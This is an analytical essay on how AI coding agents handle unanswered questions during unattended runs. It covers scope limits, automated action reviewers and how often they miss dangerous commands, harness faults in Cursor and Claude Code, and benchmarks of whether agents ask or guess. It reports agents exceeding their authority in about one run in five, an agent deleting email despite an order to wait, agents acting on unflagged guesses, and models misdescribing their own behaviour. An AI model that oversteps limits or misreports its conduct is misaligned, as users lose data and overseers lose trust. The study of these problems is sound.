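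PCP also needs estimates of how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When these estimates were wrong, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum but reached 10.3% above it in the worst case. If the estimate of availability was too low by 0.2, the singleton policy did better than PCP. An agent working with a new user would have to guess these numbers.

In the model, every answer is correct, whether it comes from the user or from the records. In the database job, though, an old design document might list the column as unused, and an agent that believed it would withdraw its question and delete data that billing still needs. Withdrawing a question is safe only if the agent's source is as reliable as the user. A harness could show the user the withdrawn question and the source in the morning, and hold back any irreversible step until the user has seen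 them.

The agents in the model also never act on a guess. Wang and colleagues suggest adding that option in future work, along with the risk that the agent will have to redo the task. The database agent would need this option at 4:20 am, when it has finished its other work and searched every record it can reach, and the user won't wake up for another three hours.

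## The case for settling questions without the user

A user who goes to bed at 11 pm with a database job still running knows that nobody will be at the desk until morning. A job that runs while its user sleeps shouldn't need the user. Similarly, a manager who goes on holiday leaves instructions and a deputy, and doesn't expect the office to stop or guess whenever something comes up.

When a user doesn't answer a question, an agent can wait, guess or continue with other work. It would be better to have the answer ready, either because the user gave it in advance or because another person or system is available to give it. When this works, the agent loses no time and the user doesn't have to correct a wrong guess.

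Users may also make better decisions in advance. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of these requests are for harmless commands, which must explain part of the gap. But the gap also suggests that people read plans properly, whereas after many permission prompts they approve the next one without much thought.

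### Planning interviews and written defaults

In a planning interview, the agent studies the project and then, while the user is still there, asks everything it expects to need to know. Claude Code's plan mode suits this kind of interview. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who approves a plan also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows.

The interview costs little compared with losing a night's work. If the user's time is worth $100 an hour and the night's work is worth $200, a 15-minute interview costs $25. It is worth doing if it raises the chance of getting through the night without a stall by more than 12.5 percentage points.

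An interview can also cover questions nobody has thought of yet. At 10 pm, the database agent didn't know that one old column would have no place in the new layout, but it could have asked what to do with any column it couldn't place. If the user had said to keep such columns and list them, the agent could have followed that instruction at 11:20 pm.

A user can write down defaults like this for each type of decision and reuse them for later jobs. For the database job, they might look like this:

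| Type of decision | Default while the user is away | When to leave it for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Names and code style | Copy what the project already does | Never |
| Data with no place in the new layout | Keep it and list it | If keeping it breaks the layout |
| Choice between two designs | Take the one that is easier to change later | If both would be hard to change |
| New software packages | Use what the project already has | If the agent can't finish without a new one |
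| Spending on computing | Up to $20 | Above $20 |
| Changes to the live database | None | Always |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Without it, the agent could treat a default as an instruction to continue regardless of what happens. Using the defaults also lowers quality somewhat. "Keep it and list it" may leave the user with a cluttered layout, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of getting a night's work done.

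### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about scope

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that asking for confirmation at every step would often be impractical. The assistant therefore has to act alone at times, within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. This scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data accessed), and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

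A product's design can fix the scope, or the assistant can negotiate it with the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings, then asks for corrections.

Once the user has agreed to a scope, the assistant must not step outside it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the job within the scope, it should ask the user for approval. An agreed scope therefore reduces the number of questions, but any question that falls outside it still has to wait for the user. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope, so the timer for an overnight job has to last until morning.

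OpenAI replaced this version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

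Some of the changes Mowshowitz lists affect unattended work. OpenAI used to treat controlling side effects as a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. It is now a user-level rule, so a user can explicitly relax it. OpenAI also added that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating. If the user has barred the main agent from the live database, the agent may not have a subagent change the database instead.

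Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's confident prediction of what a sleeping user would say about the column, which is still a guess.

The models may not follow all of this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

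### Keeping an agent inside its scope

Agents often overstep the limits that users set. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of cases. The rate may well differ in ordinary overnight work, but users who rely on written limits should want something other than the agent to enforce them.

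Workloft's *Scope-bind* (2026) describes how one small firm limits what an agent can do. Each job has a file that lists the kinds of action the agent may take, the files and websites it may use, and the database tables it may change. An ordinary program, with no model involved, checks every tool call against the list. In Workloft's own test, the program caught all 30 attempts to go beyond the scope and would have blocked none of 20 legitimate calls.

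Twenty calls are too few to rule out false alarms. If the program wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate calls, it would still pass such a test about one time in eight. For now, Workloft runs the program in a mode that logs violations without blocking them, so that a false alarm can't stall a nightly job. This also means that the program doesn't stop an agent that does overstep.

Claude Code users can also state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". In auto mode, described below, the harness blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. To give permission in advance, the user must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers only one action.

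However, Anthropic warns that a limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's memory. This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent began deleting email after Yue had told it to wait for approval. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for any limit that must hold. This is especially good advice for overnight runs, because the harness is more likely to condense long conversations.

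### The decisions Holloran kept

Holloran, whose scheduled agents have worked on eight software projects for five months, settled most routine decisions in advance. The agents take tasks in a fixed order, so they never have to ask what to do next. They first repair a broken main version, then handle proposed changes that fail their tests, then changes Holloran has commented on, and then open requests by priority.

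Holloran reserved every merge decision. The agents work under a separate account that can propose changes but can't approve or merge them. The main agent records other decisions that belong to Holloran in a questions file instead of guessing. Each question has a permanent label, so a later run can report being "blocked on D-Q2". If a task needs such a decision, or a setting that only Holloran can change, the agent assigns the task to Holloran, who can see at a glance whose turn it is.

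A second model reviews the work before it reaches Holloran. This reviewer sees the changes but not the reasoning behind them, because a model that reviews its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself. The agent has to fix whatever the reviewer finds until the reviewer reports no issues. Holloran then gets a list of the checks that ran and the findings that the agent skipped, and reads the skipped findings first.

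One run in November produced 36 proposed changes, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. This is impressive, but Holloran doesn't report how many merged changes later turned out to be wrong. If the merging took three hours, Holloran spent about five minutes on each change on average. Holloran also owns the projects and wrote the rules, whereas in a company the person who starts the job may not have the authority to settle every question it raises.

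*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for much larger groups of agents. A manager agent hands out tasks, keeps checking the results and brings the human only the decisions that a human must make.

### What automated reviewers decide

The reviewer in Holloran's setup looks for bugs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor also use a second model as a reviewer that approves or refuses actions in place of the user.

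Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Reading files and making ordinary edits inside the project need no review, since the user can inspect the edits later. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which checks what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic deliberately made the reviewer conservative, so it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the reviewer should refuse. By default, it also blocks changes to the structure of a live database.

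OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews it, considering the user's intentions and the likely harm. In the paper's illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

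Cursor's reviewer is a small, fast model that can look through the project's files before deciding whether to block an action. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

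In all three products, the agent receives a reason with the refusal and can try something safer, so a refusal doesn't stall the job the way an unanswered permission prompt does.

The reviewer makes stalls much rarer in an unattended run but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a night. At the rates in OpenAI's count, it would need a user's approval 144 times without the reviewer, and the first request would stop it until morning. With the reviewer, it would stop 0.6 times on average. If the stops are independent, the chance of at least one is still about 45%. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and the settings.

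### When refusals add up

If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. This makes sense when the user is there, because repeated refusals may mean that the reviewer doesn't know enough about the project or that the agent is pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, and a person can usually tell which. But if the third refusal comes at 2 am, the agent has to wait until morning. OpenAI's harness also stops Codex after repeated refusals.

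When Anthropic first described auto mode, Claude Code ended a headless run at this point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working without running the blocked action, unless the developer has provided a way to pass the request to someone.

The same database job may therefore stall overnight after three refusals if it runs in an open terminal window. If a script started the job, it runs to the end but may leave out an important step, and the user has to rely on the agent's report to learn whether it did. I want the harness itself to add the list of refused actions to that report.

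Reviewers can also fail. If Anthropic's servers return no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row.

Developers can avoid a reviewer by using Claude Code's dontAsk mode. Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise need the user's approval, and Claude can't use its question tool. The run never waits for input, but the developer has to anticipate everything the agent will need.

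### Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic commissioned a study of whether auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do. It hired 1,053 professional testers through an unnamed research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

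The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 dangerous ones, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

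Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study, and the testers had no work of their own to lose, so a developer with a real project at risk might check a destructive command more carefully than they did. Still, data from real use is consistent with the study's result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

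The study is less useful for judging an unattended run, because nobody is there to approve a dangerous command by reflex. An unanswered prompt blocks every dangerous command and every safe one that needed approval. Compared with waiting, auto mode gets much more work done but adds some risk, since it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. Auto mode is clearly an improvement for people who would otherwise switch the checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off before auto mode became the default.

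In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security.

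### Questions that neither method can settle

A second model that reviews the agent's actions can judge whether they are dangerous, but not what the user would prefer. Singular and plural table names are equally safe, so the reviewer would approve either. It should protect the billing records by stopping the agent from deleting the old column in the live database. But it can't tell the agent whether billing needs the column, because the user never mentioned that.

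Anthropic says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, although Claude still asks if the user's instructions depend on asking. When Claude doesn't ask, it has to guess what the user prefers, and the reviewer sees only some of the actions that follow. An agent could build on the wrong layout all night without the reviewer refusing any action. This could happen often, since in Anthropic's earlier sample Claude Code stopped to offer a choice of approaches about three times as often as it stopped to get approval.

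Decisions made in advance can include the user's preferences, but they may not fit a case the user didn't foresee. "Keep any column you can't place" works for the billing column, but not if the column holds old card numbers that the company has promised to erase. When no rule covers a case, the agent at least has a reason to ask, but when a rule applies and gives the wrong answer, it has no reason to stop. A reviewer also has little reason to object to keeping data where it already is.

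For some questions, the user is not the best person to ask. The billing department knows whether billing still reads the column, and the user may not. A written scope could name a contact there, or a colleague in another time zone who can find out, but that would settle the question at 11:20 pm only if one of them was awake.

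## Whether the agent can tell silence from an answer

All of these policies depend on knowing that nobody has answered, which the model can't check for itself because it receives only the text that the harness returns. If a synthetic reply looks like one from the user, an agent that would have waited all night may go ahead.

### The false skips in Cursor

When a user skips a question in Cursor's question tool, the harness sends the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". Baillie (2026) reported in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that the model sometimes received the same message when the user had not interacted with the question.

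Baillie first saw this in an overnight session. The agent asked four questions, received the skip message about 44 seconds later and moved on, while the questions stayed on the screen. Baillie then had an agent ask four sets of questions twice each, over about 15 hours, and submitted no answers. All eight attempts ended in a false skip, after these delays:

| What the agent asked | First run (h:min:s) | Second run (h:min:s) |
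|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one choice each | 2:35:29 | 1:39:09 |
| Two questions, one choice each | 0:18:28 | 2:19:49 |
| One long question | 0:20:30 | 2:19:06 |
| Four questions, several choices each | 3:17:24 | 2:03:24 |

Even with the longest of these delays, the database agent's 11:20 pm question would have come back marked as skipped before 2:40 am, while the user was still asleep.

Baillie suspected that the cause was on Cursor's servers or in the connection to them. The delay before each skip varied, so a fixed timer was not the cause, and the number and length of the questions made no consistent difference. The computer had not gone to sleep either, because two of the skips arrived while Baillie was using it.

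Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and traced it to dropped connections. The editor keeps a connection to Cursor's servers open while a question waits, and it can drop if it carries no data for long enough. Cursor's prompts for approving commands and edits could detect a dropped connection, but the question tool could not. It returned an empty result, which Cursor turned into the skip message. The delay before that message therefore depended on when the connection dropped.

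At least once, the skip came while Baillie was typing an answer. Cursor discarded what Baillie had typed, and the agent continued as if Baillie had declined to answer.

The wording matters because a user who deliberately skips the question about the old column has seen it and is apparently content to let the agent choose, while a dropped connection is not evidence of either. Suppose a user deliberately skips 5 questions in 100 and leaves another 10 open until the connection drops. Ten of the 15 skip messages are then false, and on a night when the user is asleep, all the skip messages are false.

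Baillie worked around the fault with a standing rule that the agent note the time before and after asking, ignore any skip message, and repeat the question as ordinary text at the end of its turn. This works because no question call is open after the turn ends for a dropped connection to close, but a user who really did skip gets the same question again. The recorded times alone would not have been enough, since someone could plausibly read and skip four questions in 44 seconds.

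Another user, skizadi_yahoo, reported in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions* that a rule telling the agent to wait didn't help. Cursor's staff replied that no custom rule could reliably prevent the fault, because the harness itself could lose its waiting state.

### Why Cursor removed the false skip

Baillie had asked Cursor to send the model a different message when a question timed out. In version 3.10, Cursor instead changed the harness so that a dropped connection no longer counts as the user skipping the question. According to Cursor's staff in the thread skizadi_yahoo started, the harness keeps the connection alive while a question is open, and if the connection drops anyway, the question stays pending after the editor reconnects.

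Cursor's repair is a better solution to this fault than a new timeout message. Accurately reporting the timeout would have helped the model, but a user who was halfway through typing would still have lost their answer. Repeating the eight tests on version 3.10 would help check whether the repair works.

A separate message would still have been useful, because other faults can also cause a false report that the user skipped a question. In *Cursor thinking I skipped questions*, Robert_Babaev described one such fault in Cursor's command-line program. Robert_Babaev had told the agent to ask as many questions as possible before settling on a plan. When the model sent several separate questions at once, the program showed only one, rejected the rest internally, and reported to the model that the user had skipped them. Robert_Babaev was at the keyboard and wanted to answer. If the program had reported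 that it never displayed the questions, the model could have asked them again.

The shared wording also seems to have made the faults harder for Cursor to diagnose. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread from June 2026, a staff member told a user that Cursor had already removed a timer that skipped questions automatically. The user then left three questions open: one untouched, one with a half-typed answer, and one with an option selected but not submitted. All three came back as skipped. The staff member asked how long the first had taken, and whether it was about six minutes or less, presumably to work out whether the old timer was still running, which the message did not show.

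### Answers that arrive late or wrong

After a false skip, the question could stay on the screen and appear to work. According to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, the model ignored anything the user submitted then, and the chat got stuck. New messages were queued until the user pressed Stop. A second user in Baillie's thread woke a sleeping computer and found the questions still on the screen, although the agent had already changed the files and finished. Cursor's staff said that version 3.10 should also stop late replies from leaving the chat stuck.

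A question that stays on screen after the agent has stopped waiting for an answer can do more harm than one that disappears. A user who returns at 7:20 am, answers "keep the column" and sees the form accept it has little reason to check whether the agent removed the column five hours earlier.

Harnesses can make the opposite mistake and report a real answer as silence. *AskQuestion* (lincos, 2026) describes a case in Cursor where the user submitted a set of answers, but the agent received a message that the user had interrupted the question. Later in the same session, the user typed "treat it as cash", but the agent reported receiving "treat it as bank payment" and built the wrong behaviour. Cursor's staff promised several fixes to the tool in version 3.8 but did not name a cause. The harness may have changed the text, or the model may have misreported it.

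Users could catch such errors if the harness showed them what had reached the agent. OpenClaw does part of this for questions that stay open while the agent works, by marking each answer in the saved conversation as queued, sending, failed or confirmed. In November 2026, Anthropic fixed a related problem in cloud sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work, by preventing a developer's hook from replacing the user's answer before Claude reads it.

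### When a headless run asks a question

A headless run has no screen of its own, but another program can start the run and show the agent's questions in a window. In June 2026, cbeaulieu-gt reported that when Open Design, a design program, ran Claude Code this way, it displayed the agent's question but the agent carried on without waiting for an answer. According to the report, Claude Code had returned an error for the unanswered question and continued the turn. If the user then picked an option, Open Design marked it "accepted" before confirming whether the answer had been delivered.

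The error misled the user more than the model, because the user saw a confirmation for a choice that might never have reached Claude. Claude had no false answer to act on. If delivery failed, Open Design sent the choice as a new message, which started another turn after the work was done.

Anthropic's documentation confirms that a headless run can continue without a person. Developers can also switch off permission prompts when they know that nobody will be available. Claude Code then refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, unless a hook allows it, and tells Claude that nobody can approve the action and not to try it again. It also removes the question tool, so Claude can't ask a question and misread the result. In one output format, the final result lists every refused action, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

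Some outside tools that an agent uses can request information from the user through a form. Under this option, Claude Code cancels the form if no hook answers it. Most such tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, in which "cancel" means that the user dismissed the form without choosing. The tool therefore receives a misleading response, because the user never saw the form. Until 31 October 2026, the same thing could happen in Claude Code's cloud sessions even with the user present, because those sessions could not yet display forms.

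### Messages that nobody typed

A false skip tells the agent to decide for itself. It is worse if the agent takes an automatic message for the user's approval.

Claude Code can receive messages from a schedule or from a webhook, an automatic notice that another service sends when something happens. A fault made it treat both as text typed by the user. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, such a message could approve a pending action. If the database agent had asked at 11:20 pm for permission to delete the column, a midnight reminder to run the tests and carry on could have counted as approval. Anthropic fixed the fault, and Claude Code now classes these messages as task notifications, which can't approve anything.

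Anthropic made a similar change to the notices Claude receives about background tasks. They now state that no human input has occurred, to stop Claude from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. A model that runs for hours can write a line that reads like the user's consent and later mistake it for actual consent.

The harness is much better placed than the model to prevent this. It receives keyboard input, scheduled messages and webhooks directly, so it can record where each message came from and accept approval only from the user's input.

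### Six things a reply should distinguish

MCP defines three replies to a form: accept, decline and cancel. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that people use them in, has the same three. Neither has a separate reply for a user who is away. The closest is "cancel", but MCP's examples of it include both a user pressing Escape and a browser failing to load, so it can mean either a choice or a technical fault. MCP suggests asking again later after a cancel, which makes sense in both cases but doesn't help when nobody is watching the run.

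An agent needs to tell six situations apart. For the question about the old column, they would have these consequences:

| What happened | What the agent may infer | What it should do about the column |
|---|---|---|
| The user answered "keep it" | The user wants this column; other columns are still undecided | Keep it |
| The user saw the question and skipped it | The user leaves the design choice to the agent, but has not approved a deletion | Choose a layout that keeps the data |
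| The user refused the deletion | The agent may not delete the column by any route | Leave it, and work on something else |
| The question timed out | Nobody has decided; the user may be thinking or away | Follow the policy for silence, and accept a later answer |
| The connection dropped | Nothing, not even whether the user saw the question | Show it again once the connection returns |
| No user is reachable in this run | Asking again is pointless | Apply a written rule if there is one; otherwise leave the column and report it |

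The second row is the easiest to get wrong. Skipping a clarifying question leaves a choice to the agent but does not give it permission to carry out that choice. OpenClaw makes explicit that even a real answer gives the agent no additional permissions.

Some harnesses already make some of these distinctions. When OpenClaw's agent needs the user to do something by hand, such as signing in to a website, the harness reports whether the user declined the step, skipped it or let it expire. If the user declined, the task ends. If the user skipped the step or let it expire, the agent may continue only with work that doesn't depend on it. For ordinary questions, however, OpenClaw reports "no_answer" whether the question expired or was cancelled.

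*Interactive Input*, from the data-management software company Pimcore, describes how the company's agent software handles unanswered questions. If the user doesn't respond within five minutes, the default limit, the model receives "No response from user (timed out)" and continues. The software handles silence differently when it pauses a long task to ask whether to continue or stop. In that case it treats silence as "stop" and saves the partial results.

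Claude Code's 60-second message in July 2026 also accurately told the model that the user might be away. Codex may be less clear. Mercer says it selects an answer when the timer ends, and if the application returns that answer without marking it as automatic, the model can't tell it from the user's choice.

Developers can already tell an agent, without a new standard, that the user has not answered. When an application refuses a tool call in Claude Code, it can attach a message that Claude will see, such as "No reply after ten minutes. The user has not decided."

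### Signs that the user is there

The agent can't tell from a timeout message, even an accurate one, whether the user is thinking or has left. The harness can check for signs that the user is present, such as whether the agent's window is in front on their screen.

Anthropic has at least tried telling the agent whether the user is present. *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)* reproduces a prompt from leaked Claude Code source, written for an unreleased mode in which the harness wakes Claude at intervals to look for work. In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that "The user is away" if the terminal window is out of focus, and that it should then lean heavily towards acting alone. If the window is in focus, the user is watching and Claude should be more collaborative.

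Window focus is weak evidence of whether a user is working on an answer. A user may switch from the terminal to a browser to check the billing department's documentation before answering, while another may go to bed and leave the terminal in focus all night.

Some invented numbers show how weak window focus is as evidence of whether the user is present. Suppose again that there is an 80% chance that the user is present when the agent asks. If the terminal is focused for 60% of users who are present and 50% of those who have left, an unfocused window lowers the chance that the user is present only to 76%. The prompt would be wrong about three-quarters of the users it described as away. Ten minutes of silence is much stronger evidence. It lowers the chance to about 3%, and a focused window then raises it to less than 4%.

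A key press or a half-typed answer is much stronger evidence that the user is present, provided that the harness uses it. In the June tests, Cursor took longer to report the half-typed answer as skipped, but still did so. A lack of detected key presses proves little, and the user may even be pressing keys that don't register. Aident's *Claude Code AskUserQuestion Frozen?* describes question cards that ignore the keyboard if they appear while the terminal is in the background, so the question stays unanswered even when the user returns and presses keys.

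Because these signs are so unreliable, the harness will sometimes wait too long for a sleeping user or let the agent guess while a present user is still thinking. Its developers have to choose which mistake to risk. *source dump of claude code*, another copy of the leaked code, shows that Claude Code favored waiting in one case. Some terminals don't report whether they are in focus, and the program treated those as focused, so Claude would act as if the user was watching.

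## What agents do when information is missing

A harness can accurately report that the user hasn't answered only after the model has asked a question. If the database agent never notices that another program might read the old column, it leaves the column out without asking, so a policy for unanswered questions doesn't apply. An agent that does notice still has to tell the user in the morning what it assumed, so that the user can correct any wrong assumptions.

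Several research groups have measured how often models notice missing information, ask about it and disclose their assumptions. The results are mostly discouraging, and nearly all come from tests where someone was available to answer.

### Five ways to handle a gap

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks in areas such as travel planning and personal finance. It excluded tasks that were mainly software engineering. Each model attempted each task three times and could search the web, run code, ask the user a question or submit an answer. Another model played the user and revealed certain facts only when asked.

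A judging model then looked for the first missing fact that could have changed the result, and sorted the agent's first response to it into one of five types. For the old column, they would look like this:

| Response | What the database agent would do |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks whether anyone needs the column, and leaves the layout unfinished until the user replies |
| Proceeds and asks | Builds a layout without the column, and asks about it at the same time |
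| Flags an assumption | Builds the layout without asking, and notes that it assumed nobody reads the column |
| Makes an unflagged assumption | Builds the layout as if it knew that nobody reads the column |
| Omits the dependent part | Leaves that table out of the new layout without explaining why |

When an agent running unattended is missing information, people variously argue that it should wait, ask while it keeps working, or make an assumption and flag it. Nobody defends making assumptions without flagging them or leaving things out without explanation, because the user then can't tell what to check.

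Agents flagged an assumption in 35.5% of the cases with missing information, averaged across 14 of the models. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to flag their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without asking or mentioning it. Someone who relies on public transport might use such a model's travel plan to book a place to stay, and only then discover that the plan assumed a car.

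Models' answers about their own behaviour are unreliable. Song and colleagues gave the same 14 models a multiple-choice questionnaire, and 62.1% of the answers named flagging assumptions as the model's typical behaviour. 91.4% of answers described asking the user questions both before and after the first result, but the models did this in only 15.9% of cases.

Instructions can change how often a model asks questions. When the researchers told two of Google's Gemma models to ask both before and after the first result, the share of runs in which they did so rose from about 6% to 53% for one and 62% for the other. Anthropic's prompts for autonomous work can have the opposite effect. Training the smaller Gemma model on recorded runs by Claude Opus 5 did not make it handle missing information more like Opus.

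The figures are rough. Three people labelled a sample of runs for all 23 behaviours in the study, and all three agreed on fewer than half the labels, though the judging model matched the majority 84% of the time. The method also covers only the first missing detail, so an agent that asks one question and then silently guesses five other details counts as having asked.

Flagging an assumption isn't always enough. *AgentAbstain* fails an agent that takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards. That standard is right for deleting a column from a live database, but too strict for work on a copy.

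### Acting without a task

An agent should notice missing information most easily when the whole task is missing. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) by replacing the user's task with "xxxx". They used 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments: 150 from household chores (ALFWorld), 150 from science experiments (ScienceWorld) and 100 from an online shop (WebShop). The model could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the original operating instructions. They prompted it to think, then either choose an action or ask the user a question.

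Five models each gave ten responses at each moment, for a total of 20,000. The table shows how often they acted and how often they asked for the task. The remaining responses were empty or unclear.

| Model | Household: acted / asked | Science: acted / asked | Shop: acted / asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% / 18.7% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 94.6% / 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% / 22.5% | 41.9% / 56.7% | 96.0% / 3.0% |
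| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% / 10.7% | 92.3% / 6.1% | 92.6% / 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% / 8.1% | 91.8% / 6.1% | 99.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% / 1.1% | 91.6% / 3.5% | 92.1% / 0.0% |

Overall, the models acted in 83% of responses. The asking rate in ScienceWorld is inflated because using its built-in command to display the task counted as asking, and that command accounts for about 93% of the asking there. Only 1,143 of the 20,000 responses (6%) were questions to the user.

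Some models acted even after writing that the task was missing. DeepSeek's model did so in about 94% of its actions. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It wrote that the user's goal was not stated, inferred from its own earlier click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains.

The missing task came up in only about 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. The analysis returned with each action was usually only about a hundred characters long, so it may have omitted doubts. Either way, a harness that stopped the agent whenever its reasoning expressed doubt would have blocked most of DeepSeek's actions but almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

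The models acted more often when the recent history suggested an obvious next step. In the household chores, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, such as opening a closed safe after carrying a phone to it, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. This is worrying for overnight work because an agent several hours into a job nearly always has an obvious next step. For a database agent that has built new tables and copied the data across, that step is to drop the old tables.

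Liu and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. A model that learns from recorded runs can often predict the next action from the previous ones without using the task. As they trained seven models this way, the models' attention to the words of the task generally fell. The models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers changed the task so that the action was wrong. One trained model correctly restated its new task, to put two phones in a safe, and then put the phone in a drawer.

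To address this, the researchers added a penalty during training that applies when the model's prediction of a recorded response depends less on the task than it did at the start. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. The experiments measured success and how well the model adapted to a changed task, so they don't show whether the model would ask more questions.

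The study shows that many agents would never end up waiting for a reply, because they would not ask. It also shows that a model can recognise a gap and act anyway, so a message that the user hasn't decided may not be enough to stop it. The study does not directly show how agents respond to silence, because the models gave one response at a time and no question went unanswered. It is also limited because no real user would type "xxxx", the operating instructions still described how to act, and some of the actions were harmless, since opening a safe could serve several goals.

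### Whether coding agents ask the right questions

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when information is missing from programming problems. The researchers deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 problems, such as how to break a tie or whether a range includes its endpoints. In each of up to six rounds, the model had to either return finished code or ask exactly one question. If the question matched one that the researchers had written in advance, the model received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that nothing was unclear on that point.

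The problems needed an average of 1.65 questions each. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model asks the right questions early. A right question in round *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 in the first round and 0.63 in the second. The researchers divide the total by the most the model could have earned in the rounds it used.

| Model | Questions per problem | Question score | Solved with full instructions | Solved with gaps and a chance to ask |
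|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 52.5% | 41.1% |

In these results, coding skill does not predict how well a model asks questions. GPT-4o was the weakest at coding and GPT-5 the strongest, yet their question scores are almost the same. Across the seven rows, the correlation between question score and success with full instructions is about −0.2, which is effectively zero for so small a sample. Extra reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask better questions either.

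Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than the problems needed, but many were about the wrong things. Models also tended to stop asking too soon. When a problem was missing two pieces of information, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time, and when three were missing, almost no model found them all. The question score does not penalize this, because a model that asks only one of three necessary questions and then stops still gets full marks.

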